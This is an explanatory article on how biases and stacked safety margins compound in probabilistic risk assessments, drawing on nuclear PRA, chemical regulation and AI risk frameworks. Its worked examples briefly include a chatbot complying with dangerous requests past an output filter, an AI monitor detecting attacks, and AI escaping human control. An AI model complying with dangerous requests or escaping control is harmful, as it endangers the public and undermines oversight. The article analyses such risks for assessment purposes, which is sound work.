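# How small biases in component estimates compound in structured AI risk assessments

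## How structured assessments turn many estimates into one number

A structured risk assessment estimates the probability of an event that is too rare or too new for its probability to be estimated by counting past cases. The assessor breaks the event into parts, gives each part a probability, a frequency or a size of harm (a *component estimate*), and combines these into a single figure, the *total*. Nuclear engineers have used this method since the 1970s. More recently, researchers have begun to apply it to risks from advanced AI, including AI-assisted biological attacks, large cyberattacks and the loss of human control over an AI system.

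Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps in a row, and each has a true probability of 0.80 given that the earlier ones have happened. The total probability is $0.80^6 = 0.262$. An assessor who puts every step at 0.75 gets $0.75^6 = 0.178$. Few reviewers would object to 0.75 when the true value is 0.80, but the total is about a third too low. An equal error in the other direction, 0.85 at every step, makes the total 44 percent too high, at 0.377, and these percentage errors grow with the number of steps.

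### Four structures and their arithmetic

A *fault tree* starts from the unwanted event, called the top event, and works backward to its causes. The branches meet at gates. An AND gate's output occurs only if every input occurs, while an OR gate needs just one. If the inputs A and B are independent, an AND gate multiplies their probabilities, and an OR gate gives $1 - (1 - p_A)(1 - p_B)$, which is close to $p_A + p_B$ when both probabilities are small.

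For a chatbot to give a user dangerous instructions, the model has to comply with the request (say, with probability 0.10), and the instructions have to get past an output filter, either because the filter misclassifies them (0.05) or because it is offline (0.01). The OR gate for the filter gives $1 - 0.95 \times 0.99 = 0.0595$. The AND gate above it gives $0.10 \times 0.0595 = 0.00595$, or about six in a thousand.

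Real trees can have thousands of gates, so analysts usually reduce them to *minimal cut sets*. A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is sufficient for the top event, but would not be if any one of them were removed. The chatbot's tree has two, "model complies and filter misjudges" (0.005) and "model complies and filter is offline" (0.001). The analyst multiplies the probabilities within each set and then combines the sets as if through an OR gate. Adding them gives 0.006, slightly above the exact figure, because the case in which all three events occur is counted twice.

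An *event tree* runs forward from an initiating event and branches at each point where a safeguard might hold or fail. Suppose intruders try to steal a company's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) ten times a year, monitoring misses 20 percent of the attempts, and access controls fail against 10 percent of those that monitoring misses. In an average year, monitoring catches 8 attempts, access controls stop another 1.8, and 0.2 succeed, which is one theft every five years. Analysts calculate this by multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities along each path, then adding the results for paths that end in the same outcome. If a theft does 50 million dollars of damage, the expected loss is 10 million dollars a year. Engineers often combine the two kinds of tree, using a fault tree to calculate the probability that a safeguard fails at its branch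 of the event tree.

A *multi-stage argument* is a single path through an event tree, usually in prose. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, give a three-step version:

$$P(\text{harmful scenario}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misused} \mid \text{exists}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misused})$$

With values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the total is 0.01. The vertical bar means "given", so the last factor is a *conditional probability*, the probability of harm if the capability exists and somebody has already misused it. This may differ a good deal from how likely harm looks today. A single path also leaves out every other route to the same harm, so its total can be too low even if the estimate for each step is exactly right.

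A *safety case* is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. There is no agreed rule for combining confidence in its claims into one number. The simplest treatment assumes that the argument needs every claim to be true and that the claims are independent, so their probabilities are multiplied: four claims at 0.95 each give 0.81. The remaining 0.19 is the probability that at least one claim is false, not the probability of an accident. Wisakanto and colleagues regard this dependence on every claim as a weakness of safety cases, since one failed claim about a model's abilities or its safeguards can invalidate the whole argument. Overstating confidence in each claim of a safety case understates the risk, whereas overstating the probability of each step in an argument for catastrophe overstates it.

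### Bias, random error, uncertainty and conservatism

People use these four words loosely, but the rest of the subject depends on the differences between them. One step of the six-step chain, with its true probability of 0.80, is enough to show those differences.

Suppose many assessors estimate that step. If their answers scatter evenly around the true value of 0.80, the misses are *random error*, and the average approaches 0.80 as more people answer. If the answers scatter around 0.75, they have a *bias* of minus 0.05, and the average approaches 0.75 instead. Errors can also cancel across the steps of a chain. If an assessor puts three of the six steps at 0.75 and three at 0.85, every estimate is off by 0.05, but the total is 0.259, close to the correct 0.262. When all six estimates were too low by 0.05, the total was 0.178. A *shared bias* pushes several component estimates the same way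 because they have a common source, such as one assessor's temperament, one dataset or one background assumption.

*Uncertainty* reflects the limits of what the assessor knows, and it need not involve a mistake. An assessor who puts the step between 0.65 and 0.90 may have chosen a reasonable range, or a bias may have shifted the whole range downward. Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) divides uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. Here, parameter uncertainty is about which number is right, model uncertainty is about whether the step is a sensible way to describe what would happen, and completeness uncertainty is about what the assessor has left out. Of the three, only parameter uncertainty is easy to express as a range around 0.80.

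*Conservatism* is a deliberate shift toward caution. An assessor whose best estimate is 0.80 enters 0.85 to avoid understating the danger. These margins compound just as biases do, so adding one to each of six estimates raises their product from 0.262 to 0.377. Unlike a bias, the margin has a size and direction that the assessor knows and can write down, so a reader can take it out again. If nobody writes it down, the next person in the process may add another margin on top. The cautious direction also depends on the structure, since caution means raising the probability of a step toward catastrophe but lowering the probability of a claim in a safety case.

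In practice nobody knows that the true value is 0.80, and nobody can tell from an entry of 0.75 alone whether bias, bad luck or policy produced it.

### From reactor accidents to AI

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe the NRC's 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. There had been far too few reactor meltdowns to calculate a failure rate, but pumps, valves and power supplies failed often enough to leave records. The study therefore split the accident into observable events like these, gave each a probability, and used the logic of the trees to combine the probabilities. Engineers call this practice *probabilistic risk assessment*, or PRA.

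Other engineers did not adopt it immediately. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, which led the agency to avoid quantitative risk analysis and rely on qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident in 1986. The nuclear industry turned to PRA after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and the standard manual, Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues' *Fault Tree Handbook*, was published in 1981.

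Classical PRA assumes that engineers can list the ways a system can fail before it fails. Jackson and colleagues point out that this assumption fits poorly with AI systems whose decision logic is opaque and whose surroundings are open-ended. A neural network also can't be divided into components with known failure rates, as a power grid can. Wisakanto and colleagues' "PRA for AI" framework therefore breaks down the scenario instead of the machine. Assessors work through a taxonomy of the system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and of the parts of society it could affect. For each entry, they write causal chains that lead from the system to a harm, then estimate the steps. Wisakanto and colleagues released the framework as a spreadsheet workbook, which was in early user testing when they described it.

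Few steps in such a chain have a record like a pump's, so the framework uses coarse bands. Likelihood level LL-8 covers probabilities from one in ten to certainty, LL-7 covers one in a hundred to one in ten, and the lower levels continue down mostly by factors of ten. Six severity levels range from a single death to more than 500 million. A table then converts each pair of likelihood and severity levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that bands make estimation tractable and guard against false precision.

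Bands absorb some bias, but an error can still change the result when the true total is near the edge of a band. Both totals from the six-step chain, 0.262 and 0.178, fall in LL-8, so the error does not change the band. If the true total were 0.12, the same proportional error would give about 0.08, which falls in LL-7. For a harm in the "severe" class (700 deaths or more), this would lower the risk level from 7 to 6.

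The protection is weaker if assessors multiply bands instead of numbers. Under the framework, assessors record likelihood levels for the relevant steps as well as for the final outcome. If three steps are each in LL-7, their product could be anywhere between one in a million and one in a thousand. That range covers three likelihood levels, so the risk level for a severe harm could be 2, 3 or 4. An assessor who habitually pictures the top of each band will get a result near the top of that range, even if every step is in the correct band.

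The framework also has a documented conservative rule. When team members still disagree after comparing their reasons, they use the highest estimate, which is meant to prevent underestimation. The headline figure, however, is the maximum risk level across all scenarios, so it doesn't show how risks add up. For example, twenty independent scenarios with a one in 200 chance each belong to LL-6. The chance that at least one of them happens is about 9.5 percent, which belongs to LL-7, but the maximum is still LL-6. The headline figure can therefore understate the overall risk even though the rule for individual entries tends to raise estimates, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel. The framework presents the maximum as the worst level assigned to any scenario and warns that reducing an assessment to one number loses information, but a hurried reader may mistake it for the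 overall risk.

### What the EU and California ask for

Such totals are starting to matter outside research because two sets of rules now call for assessments of this general kind. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, its drafting chairs describe it as a voluntary tool and say they wrote the safety chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under these duties. A company that signs commits to "estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk it identifies, using risk-modelling and estimation methods that are "at least state-of-the-art".

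The Code does not specify those methods. The estimate may be a probability distribution, a risk matrix or a one-word score such as "moderate". It matters because signatories may put a model on the market only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable.

That determination must include a safety margin. The margin must account for, among other things, evaluations that fail to draw out a model's full abilities and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Both are possible sources of bias in the sense above, and the Code handles them through conservatism. It doesn't specify how large the margin should be, or whether a company should apply it once to the total or separately to each component estimate, which the six-step chain shows are very different choices.

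California's SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The definition gives numerical thresholds for severity but describes likelihood only as "foreseeable" and "material".

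Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess such risks, release summaries of the assessments and their results when they deploy a new frontier model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from their own internal use. The statute prescribes no method for any of this, and companies have no agreed method to adopt. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what state-of-the-art AI risk modelling is. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most AI-specific risk standards predate general-purpose systems and address narrow ones.

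SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances. That exemption seems to cover a total that is badly wrong only because six defensible inputs are all biased in the same direction.

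## How a small bias in each estimate changes the total

The six-step chain lost about a third of its total because each estimate was 0.05 too low, and logarithms show where that third comes from. Let step $i$ have a true probability of $p_i$, and suppose the assessor enters $r_i p_i$, so that $r_i$ is the ratio of the estimate to the truth. In a chain of $n$ steps, the estimated total $\hat{T}$ and the true total $T$ then satisfy

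$$\ln\frac{\hat{T}}{T} = \ln r_1 + \ln r_2 + \cdots + \ln r_n$$

The ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. How large the sum gets depends mostly on whether its terms have the same sign.

### Growth with n and with its square root

With a shared bias, every step has the same ratio $r$, and the total is wrong by a factor of $r^n$. In the example, $r = 0.75/0.80 = 0.9375$, whose logarithm is −0.0645. Over six steps, the logarithms add up to −0.387, and $e^{-0.387} = 0.68$, so the total is 32 percent too low.

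Suppose instead that the errors are just as large, but the assessor is as likely to err upward as downward, independently at each step. Variances of independent errors add, so if each logarithmic error has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, their sum has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. For six steps, that is $0.0645 \times \sqrt{6} = 0.158$, a typical error of about 16 percent in either direction. With 24 steps, the shared bias would make the total 79 percent too low, while the typical random error would be about 32 percent.

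Real estimates contain both kinds of error. If each of $n$ estimates has a bias of $b$ and a random scatter of $s$, both measured in logarithms, the bias contributes $nb$ to the error in the total and the scatter typically contributes $s\sqrt{n}$. The bias contribution is larger once $n$ exceeds $(s/b)^2$. A bias a third the size of the scatter would be hard to notice in any single estimate, but it matters more than the scatter in a chain of more than nine steps.

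Rough calculations with many factors are often more accurate than the errors in their factors would suggest, because errors in random directions partly cancel. If nine factors are each off by a factor of 2 in random directions, the product is typically off by a factor of 8, compared with 512 if all nine are off in the same direction.

*Expected value and uncertainty without full Monte Carlo*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the square-root rule in terms of ranges. The rule applies to *lognormal* quantities, whose logarithms are normally distributed. If the 95th percentile of each of $N$ independent inputs is $r$ times its 5th percentile, the same ratio for their product is $r^{\sqrt{N}}$. For four inputs with $r = 10$, the product's 95th percentile is 100 times its 5th. Multiplying all the low ends together and all the high ends together would give a ratio of 10,000.

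*Propagation of Uncertainty in Risk Analysis and Safety Integrity Level Composition* (2015) proposes a rougher rule for engineers, which adds about 50 percent to the uncertainty for the first addition or multiplication and about 30 percent for each one after that. The paper uses this rule to justify a common practice in methods that work with bands, making the input bands narrower (a factor of about 3.2, the square root of 10) than the output bands (a factor of 10). Wisakanto and colleagues' AI framework mostly uses tenfold bands for both. Narrower input bands would also limit bias shared across estimates. An assessor who always pictures the top of a band instead of its middle (on a logarithmic scale) overstates a three-step product by a factor of 32 with tenfold bands, but by less than 6 with the narrower ones.

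### AND gates and OR gates

Estimates under an AND gate are multiplied together. Suppose three barriers must all fail before an accident can happen, and each fails with a true probability of 0.12. An assessor who enters 0.10 for each gets a total of 0.0010 instead of 0.0017. The total is 42 percent too low, although each input is only 17 percent too low.

Bias does not compound in the same way at an OR gate. Suppose any of ten independent paths can lead to the accident, each with a true probability of 0.012, and the assessor enters 0.010 for each. The ratio of estimate to truth is the same as for the barriers, but the total is 16 percent too low, at 0.096 instead of 0.114. With probabilities this small, the total is close to the sum of the path probabilities. If every term in a sum is a sixth too low, the sum is also a sixth too low, however many terms there are.

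Random errors also matter less under an OR gate. When ten similar paths each have an independent error of 17 percent, the errors partly average out, and the sum is typically off by about 5 percent. In a product, shared bias and random error both grow with the number of inputs, but the bias grows faster. In a sum of similar terms, adding more terms shrinks the random error as a percentage of the total but leaves the percentage bias unchanged.

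Compounding can still be hard to see in an OR gate's total when the inputs are large. If ten paths each have a true probability of 0.30 and the assessor enters 0.25, the total is 0.94 instead of 0.97, which is a small difference. But the probability that none of the paths leads to the accident is a product of ten factors, and the assessor's figure for it is 0.056, twice the true value of 0.028.

Most trees contain both kinds of gate. When the probabilities are small and every estimate is off by the same ratio $r$, the contribution of a minimal cut set with $m$ events changes by a factor of $r^m$, so the bias distorts large cut sets more than small ones. This can reverse a ranking. Suppose one accident sequence occurs only if the three barriers all fail, which has a true probability of 0.0017, and another is caused by a single event with a true probability of 0.0015. If the assessor puts every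 input a sixth too low, the estimates fall to 0.0010 for the first sequence and 0.00125 for the second, so the less likely sequence looks more urgent to fix.

### When biases cancel

In a tree made only of AND and OR gates, raising the probability of a basic event can never lower the total, so if every estimate is too low, the total can't come out too high. Biases cancel only if they push the total in opposite directions. Under an AND gate, their ratios have to offset each other, so an assessor who doubles one input and halves another still gets the right product. Under an OR gate, the absolute changes have to match. Doubling a path at 0.01 and halving one at 0.02 leaves the sum at 0.03, but doubling 0.01 and halving 0.10 lowers the sum from 0.11 to 0.07.

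A single mistaken belief that affects estimates of both attack and defense can produce opposing errors, but how nearly they cancel depends on the numbers. Suppose an AI-assisted attack gets past a company's access controls with probability 0.20, and an AI monitor catches 80 percent of the attacks that get past. An assessor who underrates AI in general might enter 0.15 and 75 percent. The estimated chance of an undetected breach is then $0.15 \times 0.25 = 0.0375$, very close to the true 0.04. If the monitor instead catches 95 percent and the assessor enters 90, the estimate is 0.015 and the true value is 0.010, so the same five-point errors overstate the risk by half.

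The parts of an estimate may be wrong even when the total is about right. Analysts of nuclear plants usually model the largest contributors to risk in detail and use cruder, more cautious methods for the smaller ones. *RG 1.174*, an NRC guide to judging proposed plant changes, warns that combining such results mixes conservative and nonconservative biases. It considers this a particular concern for importance measures, the figures that rank contributors to the total.

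*Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* points out that in more complicated models, two assumptions that are each cautious on their own can fail to be cautious together. This can't happen in a plain product, only in a model where the effect of one assumption depends on the other.

### Points, ratios and odds

In the monitor example, lowering the catch rate from 95 to 90 percent removed about a twentieth of the monitor's successes but doubled its failures. A phrase such as "these estimates are 5 percent too low" is therefore ambiguous until somebody states the scale. An assessor who enters 0.75 for a true 0.80 has subtracted 5 percentage points, or multiplied the probability by 0.9375, or multiplied the odds by 0.75. The *odds* are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so they have fallen from 4 to 1 to 3 to 1. These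 three descriptions agree at 0.80 and disagree nearly everywhere else:

| True probability | Minus 5 points | Probability × 0.9375 | Odds × 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.469 | 0.429 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.094 | 0.077 |
| 0.01 | impossible | 0.0094 | 0.0075 |

Understating one probability in a product by five percentage points lowers the product by only about 5 percent if the true value is 0.99, but by 10 percent if it is 0.50 and by 50 percent if it is 0.10. Expressing bias as a ratio doesn't always work for high probabilities. An assessor can overstate 0.10 by 20 percent, but not 0.90, because the result would exceed 1. Expressing bias as a factor that multiplies the odds avoids this problem, because the resulting probability always stays between 0 and 1.

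The right scale for measuring a bias depends on its source. If an incident database misses a fifth of all incidents, every frequency based on it is too low by the same ratio, so the bias is best measured as a ratio of frequencies. If an assessor misjudges how strongly a piece of evidence supports several claims, the bias is best measured in odds, because under Bayes' rule evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by a factor that does not depend on the starting odds.

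The choice greatly affects the total for a chain. Cutting the odds by a quarter at each of six steps makes the estimated probability that all six hold 2 percent too low if every true probability is 0.99, 32 percent too low if it is 0.80, and 79 percent too low if it is 0.10. In the 0.99 case, the same bias raises the estimated chance that at least one step fails from 0.059 to 0.077, an error of about a third.

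### Deliberate caution compounds too

The arithmetic is the same when the assessor shifts the estimates on purpose. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) considers a risk calculated by multiplying independent inputs, each set at the same high percentile of its own distribution. The result falls at a higher percentile of the risk distribution than the one chosen for the inputs. How much higher depends on the number of inputs, their relative uncertainties and the percentile chosen.

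Suppose a risk estimate is the product of four independent lognormal inputs, each with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ on the logarithmic scale. The 95th percentile of each input is $1.645\sigma$ above its median on that scale, so multiplying the four 95th percentiles gives a figure $6.58\sigma$ above the median of the product. By the square-root rule, the logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of only $2\sigma$, which puts the figure $6.58/2 = 3.29$ standard deviations above the median, at about the 99.95th percentile. The chance of an underestimate is then about 1 in 2,000, even if the assessor meant it to be 1 in 20.

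For $n$ such inputs, the product is $1.645\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations above its median. With two inputs, that is the 99th percentile. El-Shanawany (2014) got the same result in *Understanding Relative Risk* when he multiplied two lognormal failure probabilities. The product's true 95th percentile was 3.7 in a million, but multiplying the two separate 95th percentiles gave 14 in a million, which was the product's 99th percentile.

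The percentile does not measure how large the exaggeration is, so Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, compared it with a second measure, the ratio $F$ of the calculated risk to the risk at the intended percentile. In the four-input example, $F$ is 1.44 if each input's 95th percentile is 1.2 times its median, 9 if it is three times the median, and 100 if it is ten times. The calculated risk is at the 99.95th percentile in all three cases. Cullen also examined five simulation analyses from the literature and found that conservatism compounded dramatically in some and much less in others.

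The difference arises partly because inputs rarely have equal spreads. If one of the four has ten times the logarithmic spread of each of the others, setting all of them at the 95th percentile puts the product at about the 98th. Compounding is also weaker if the inputs tend to be high or low together, and it disappears if they always rise and fall together.

Compounding can make an agency's guidance stricter than its own policy. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided that, after the cleanup of a toxic waste site, no more than 5 to 10 percent of the people potentially exposed should face a cancer risk above its goal. According to *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, the agency then issued guidance that combined so many cautious assumptions that cleanups would have to protect people far more than the policy required. How much protection is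 worth paying for is a policy decision, which the EPA had already made, and the agency changed it through the guidance without saying so.

### The dispute over stacked conservatism

*Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide from a group of UK nuclear operators called the Safety Case Forum, gives uncertainty as the main reason for caution, especially where a small change in an input has a disproportionate effect. For example, a radioactive liquid at the top of its plausible range might heat itself and start accident sequences that an analysis of the average liquid would never include. Caution is also convenient, because if an operator can treat every sealed source as if it were the strongest one and still show that the facility is safe, nobody needs to analyze the sources separately. *Aggregate Consumer Exposure and Risk Assessment in the EU* describes a similar approach to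 consumer chemicals, in which assessors start with pessimistic assumptions and refine them only if the product fails the test.

In the guide's example, if the values assumed for the amount of material, the fraction released and the effectiveness of decontamination are each ten times worse than the best estimate, the calculated dose to a worker is 1,000 times too high. One operator worked out both "worst case" and "best estimate" doses and found that the worst case was about 200 times higher. A review then showed that the best estimate already contained many cautious assumptions and was conservative enough by itself.

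Exaggeration of this kind wastes money and can also make a facility less safe. Engineers at one site installed a radiation interlock to keep people away from fuel on a ramp. When they tested it with real fuel, the door still opened because the dose rate was too low to trip the system. Another facility had four cooling coils to deal with a pessimistic heat load, and they cooled the liquid too much. Staff took two coils out of use, but an idle coil could leak, fill with radioactive liquid and carry it outside the shielding when someone restarted it. A cautious analysis can also require extra inspections that expose maintenance workers to real doses, to prevent an accident whose estimated dose comes mostly from cautious assumptions.

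The guide has an example of the opposite error. Someone writing a safety case learned that a facility had had two fires in ten years, argued that they would not happen again, and entered a fire frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year. The record suggests 1 in 5. If that is right, the entry is too low by a factor of 2,000, which more than cancels three tenfold margins elsewhere in the calculation. The Safety Case Forum regards underestimates like this as rarer, at least in its own industry.

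It recommends aiming for caution in the total rather than in every input, by setting about two inputs near their 95th percentiles and the rest at their means. This works well in the four-input example. If each input's 95th percentile is three times its median, the result is at about the 98th percentile of the total. That is 1.6 times the true 95th percentile, compared with 9 times when all four inputs are set at their 95th percentiles. Jamali (2015), in *Achieving reasonable conservatism in nuclear safety analyses*, prefers the mean for uncertain inputs. When uncertainties have a long upper tail, the mean moves toward higher percentiles as the uncertainty grows, which builds in some caution. Using means also avoids compounding, because the product of the means of independent inputs is the mean of their product.

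The European Food Safety Authority uses a method that does not require inputs to be independent. In an example from *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, analysts choose values for four inputs so that each input has a 2.5 percent chance of exceeding its value, which adds up to 10 percent. If the result rises with every input, it can exceed the figure calculated from those values only when at least one input exceeds its chosen value. The probability of exceeding that figure is therefore at most 10 percent, however the inputs depend on one another. If the inputs are independent, the actual probability can be far below 10 percent.

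Defenders of conservatism have a good reply to part of this. In *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative*, Finkel accepts that a product of five cautious estimates is very unlikely to be too low, but argues that the criticism confuses how often an estimate is too low with how far it falls short. In a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes, the average radon level was about 10 picocuries per liter, but only about 20 percent of homes exceeded it because a few very high values pulled the average up. One member of a divided National Academies committee took the argument further in *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, an appendix written for those who favored caution. If an input is uncertain by a factor of 25 in either direction (one standard deviation), its mean is close to its 95th percentile. With wider uncertainty, the 95th percentile falls below the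 mean, and multiplying several such "cautious" values gives less than the average risk.

The mathematics is right, but the 95th percentile of a lognormal input falls below the mean only if that percentile is more than 200 times the median. Doses, frequencies and financial losses may be that uncertain, but a step with a probability of 0.10 or 0.80 can't be, because no probability exceeds 1. Finkel's reply therefore applies better to the frequency of a catastrophe or the size of the damage than to the middle steps of a multi-stage argument.

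Chemical regulators often divide an apparently safe dose by several default factors, including one for differences between animals and humans and another for differences among humans. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* notes that calling the result too cautious assumes each factor is a worst case. If the factors are closer to typical values, multiplying them does not make the result too cautious.

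### How a cautious baseline makes a comparison too optimistic

A total that is too high is safe to rely on when someone compares it with a fixed limit, since the true risk is lower. It may not be safe when someone uses the same model to estimate how much worse things would be without a safeguard.

El-Shanawany gives an example with two independent barriers, both of which must fail for an accident to happen. The best estimate is that each fails one time in 1,000, but a cautious analyst enters one in 100. With both barriers working, the chance of an accident is 1 in 10,000 in the cautious model and 1 in a million in the best estimate. When maintenance takes one barrier out of service, the cautious figure rises 100-fold to 1 in 100, while the best estimate rises 1,000-fold to 1 in 1,000. If maintenance takes 12 hours a year, those hours account for 12 percent of the year's risk in the cautious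 model and 58 percent in the best estimate. A manager who relies on the cautious model will therefore underestimate the share of risk that comes from maintenance.

Removing a barrier that fails with probability $p$ multiplies the risk by $1/p$. If the estimate of $p$ is ten times too high, this multiplier comes out ten times too low. In El-Shanawany's example, only the *relative* increase is understated. The absolute increase is still too high in the cautious model, because the estimated failure probability of the remaining barrier is also too high.

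The estimated absolute increase in risk from removing a safeguard is too small when the caution applies mainly to that safeguard. In the chatbot example, the true risk per request is about 0.006 with the output filter and would be 0.10 without it, nearly 17 times as high. If the developer doubts the filter and enters a failure rate of 50 percent "to be safe", the estimated risk with the filter is 0.05, and removing it appears only to double the risk. The apparent increase is 0.05 instead of 0.094. If the developer assumes the filter always fails, removing it appears to add no risk.

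In *Characterizing Fire PRA Quantitative Models*, Saunders and Burns (2014) replaced ten assumptions they considered too cautious in the fire risk models of three US nuclear plants. Each change alone lowered the calculated frequency of core damage by between 0 and 72 percent, and together they lowered it by up to about a factor of ten. At one plant, the changes raised one scenario's share of the fire risk from about 5 percent to about 40 percent.

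The combined effect is smaller than the product of the ten separate reductions, which for one plant would be a factor of about 160. This is probably because fire risk is a sum over many scenarios, several corrections mostly affect the same ones, and the total can't fall below the risk from the scenarios they leave unchanged. The tenfold figure also depends on the accuracy of the replacement assumptions. Saunders and Burns worked for an engineering consultancy that had developed one of these assumptions, which the NRC had declined to endorse for regulatory use.

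Saunders and Burns warn that cautious models may also hide changes in risk, though they did not measure this effect. It matters because the NRC's guidelines depend on such changes. If a proposal raises the frequency of core damage by less than one in a million per reactor-year, the NRC will normally consider it without a calculation of the plant's total core damage frequency. The NRC normally won't consider a proposal that raises the frequency by more than one in 100,000 per reactor-year.

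Reusing the same margin causes a related problem. The Safety Case Forum describes operators who answer a series of unexpected findings by pointing each time to the same conservative assumption. Suppose a calculation has a tenfold margin, and three findings each triple the risk. The margin covers any two of the findings, which together raise the risk ninefold, but not all three, which raise it 27-fold.

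A margin on the known parts of a model also may not cover what the model leaves out. El-Shanawany counts at least three severe accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in roughly 15,000 reactor-years, or about one per 5,000 reactor-years. He concedes that this simple count ignores differences between sites and improvements in design, but he takes it as a strong indication that risk models may be missing significant contributors. He thinks cautious estimates for the known accident sequences help to hide such omissions, because analysts can then assume that the total must be conservative too.

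## Why people's component estimates are biased

The safety margins in the last few examples were deliberate, but most biases in component estimates are accidental. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found several biases that shift probability estimates in a predictable direction, which often depends on how the question divides up the event.

### Judging a chain or a set of alternatives in one go

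In Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), people chose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a combination of events. *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) describes bets of this kind with marbles. Drawing a red marble from a bag that is half red has a probability of 0.50. Drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90 percent red, putting the marble back each time, has a probability of $0.9^7 = 0.48$. Drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10 percent red has a probability of $1 - 0.9^7 = 0.52$. Most people preferred seven in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to at least one in seven, which reverses the order of the probabilities.

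People estimating the chances of repeated draws stayed too close to the probability of a single draw. A 90 percent chance of success on each draw makes seven successes in a row look likely, and a 10 percent chance makes even one success in seven look unlikely. People therefore overestimate conjunctions ("all of these happen") and underestimate disjunctions ("at least one of these happens"). Beyth-Marom's *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* found that people overestimated conjunctions of both repeated and one-off events, whether or not the events were causally linked. In Carlson and Yates's *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, people very often rated "A or B" as less likely than one of the two alone, although it can't be. Carlson and Yates think people do something like averaging. The average of 0.6 and 0.2 is 0.4, which is too low for "A or B" (at least 0.6) and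 too high for "A and B" (at most 0.2).

A structured assessment seems to avoid overestimating conjunctions, since anyone who multiplies seven probabilities of 0.9 gets 0.48, whatever their intuition. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) found that people overestimated less when memory aids showed them the component probabilities, but not when they had more experience with the component events.

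The steps in an assessment usually contain smaller steps. "The attackers build working malware" is a chain of sub-steps that must all succeed, while "the attackers get into the network" is a set of alternatives, because a stolen password, a software flaw or a dishonest employee would each be enough. The assessor judges each of these as a single event, so the first estimate tends to be too high and the second too low. If four steps each contain three hidden sub-steps with a probability of 0.9, each step's true probability is 0.73. An assessor who estimates each step at 0.80 gets a total probability of 0.41 instead of 0.28. In a set of alternative pathways, the same error of about 10 percent in each estimate would make the total only about 10 percent too high.

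### Branches missing from the tree

In Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (1978), people looked at a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full diagram had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) plus "all other problems". Some people saw a version with three of the six branches missing. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each category on their diagram.

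If people had noticed what was missing, they would have moved the missing branches' share into "other". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, report what they did instead:

| Who saw the pruned tree | Branches removed | "Other" in the full tree | Correct "other" in the pruned tree | Actual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
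| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The "correct" figures come from the answers of similar people who saw the full tree, not from repair records. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41 percent of the missing share into "other", compared with 16 percent for the students who saw the same pruned tree, though the groups of mechanics were small. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures less likely overall. Leaving out branches can therefore lower an assessor's estimate of the top event as well as change how they divide it among causes.

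One explanation is that people fail to think of the causes missing from a fault tree. Russo and Kolzow's *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) tested this against two others: that people are unsure which category a cause belongs to, and that the experiment's cover story affects how much they trust the tree. The study found that failing to think of causes is a broad threat to probability estimates, and that unclear categories add to the problem.

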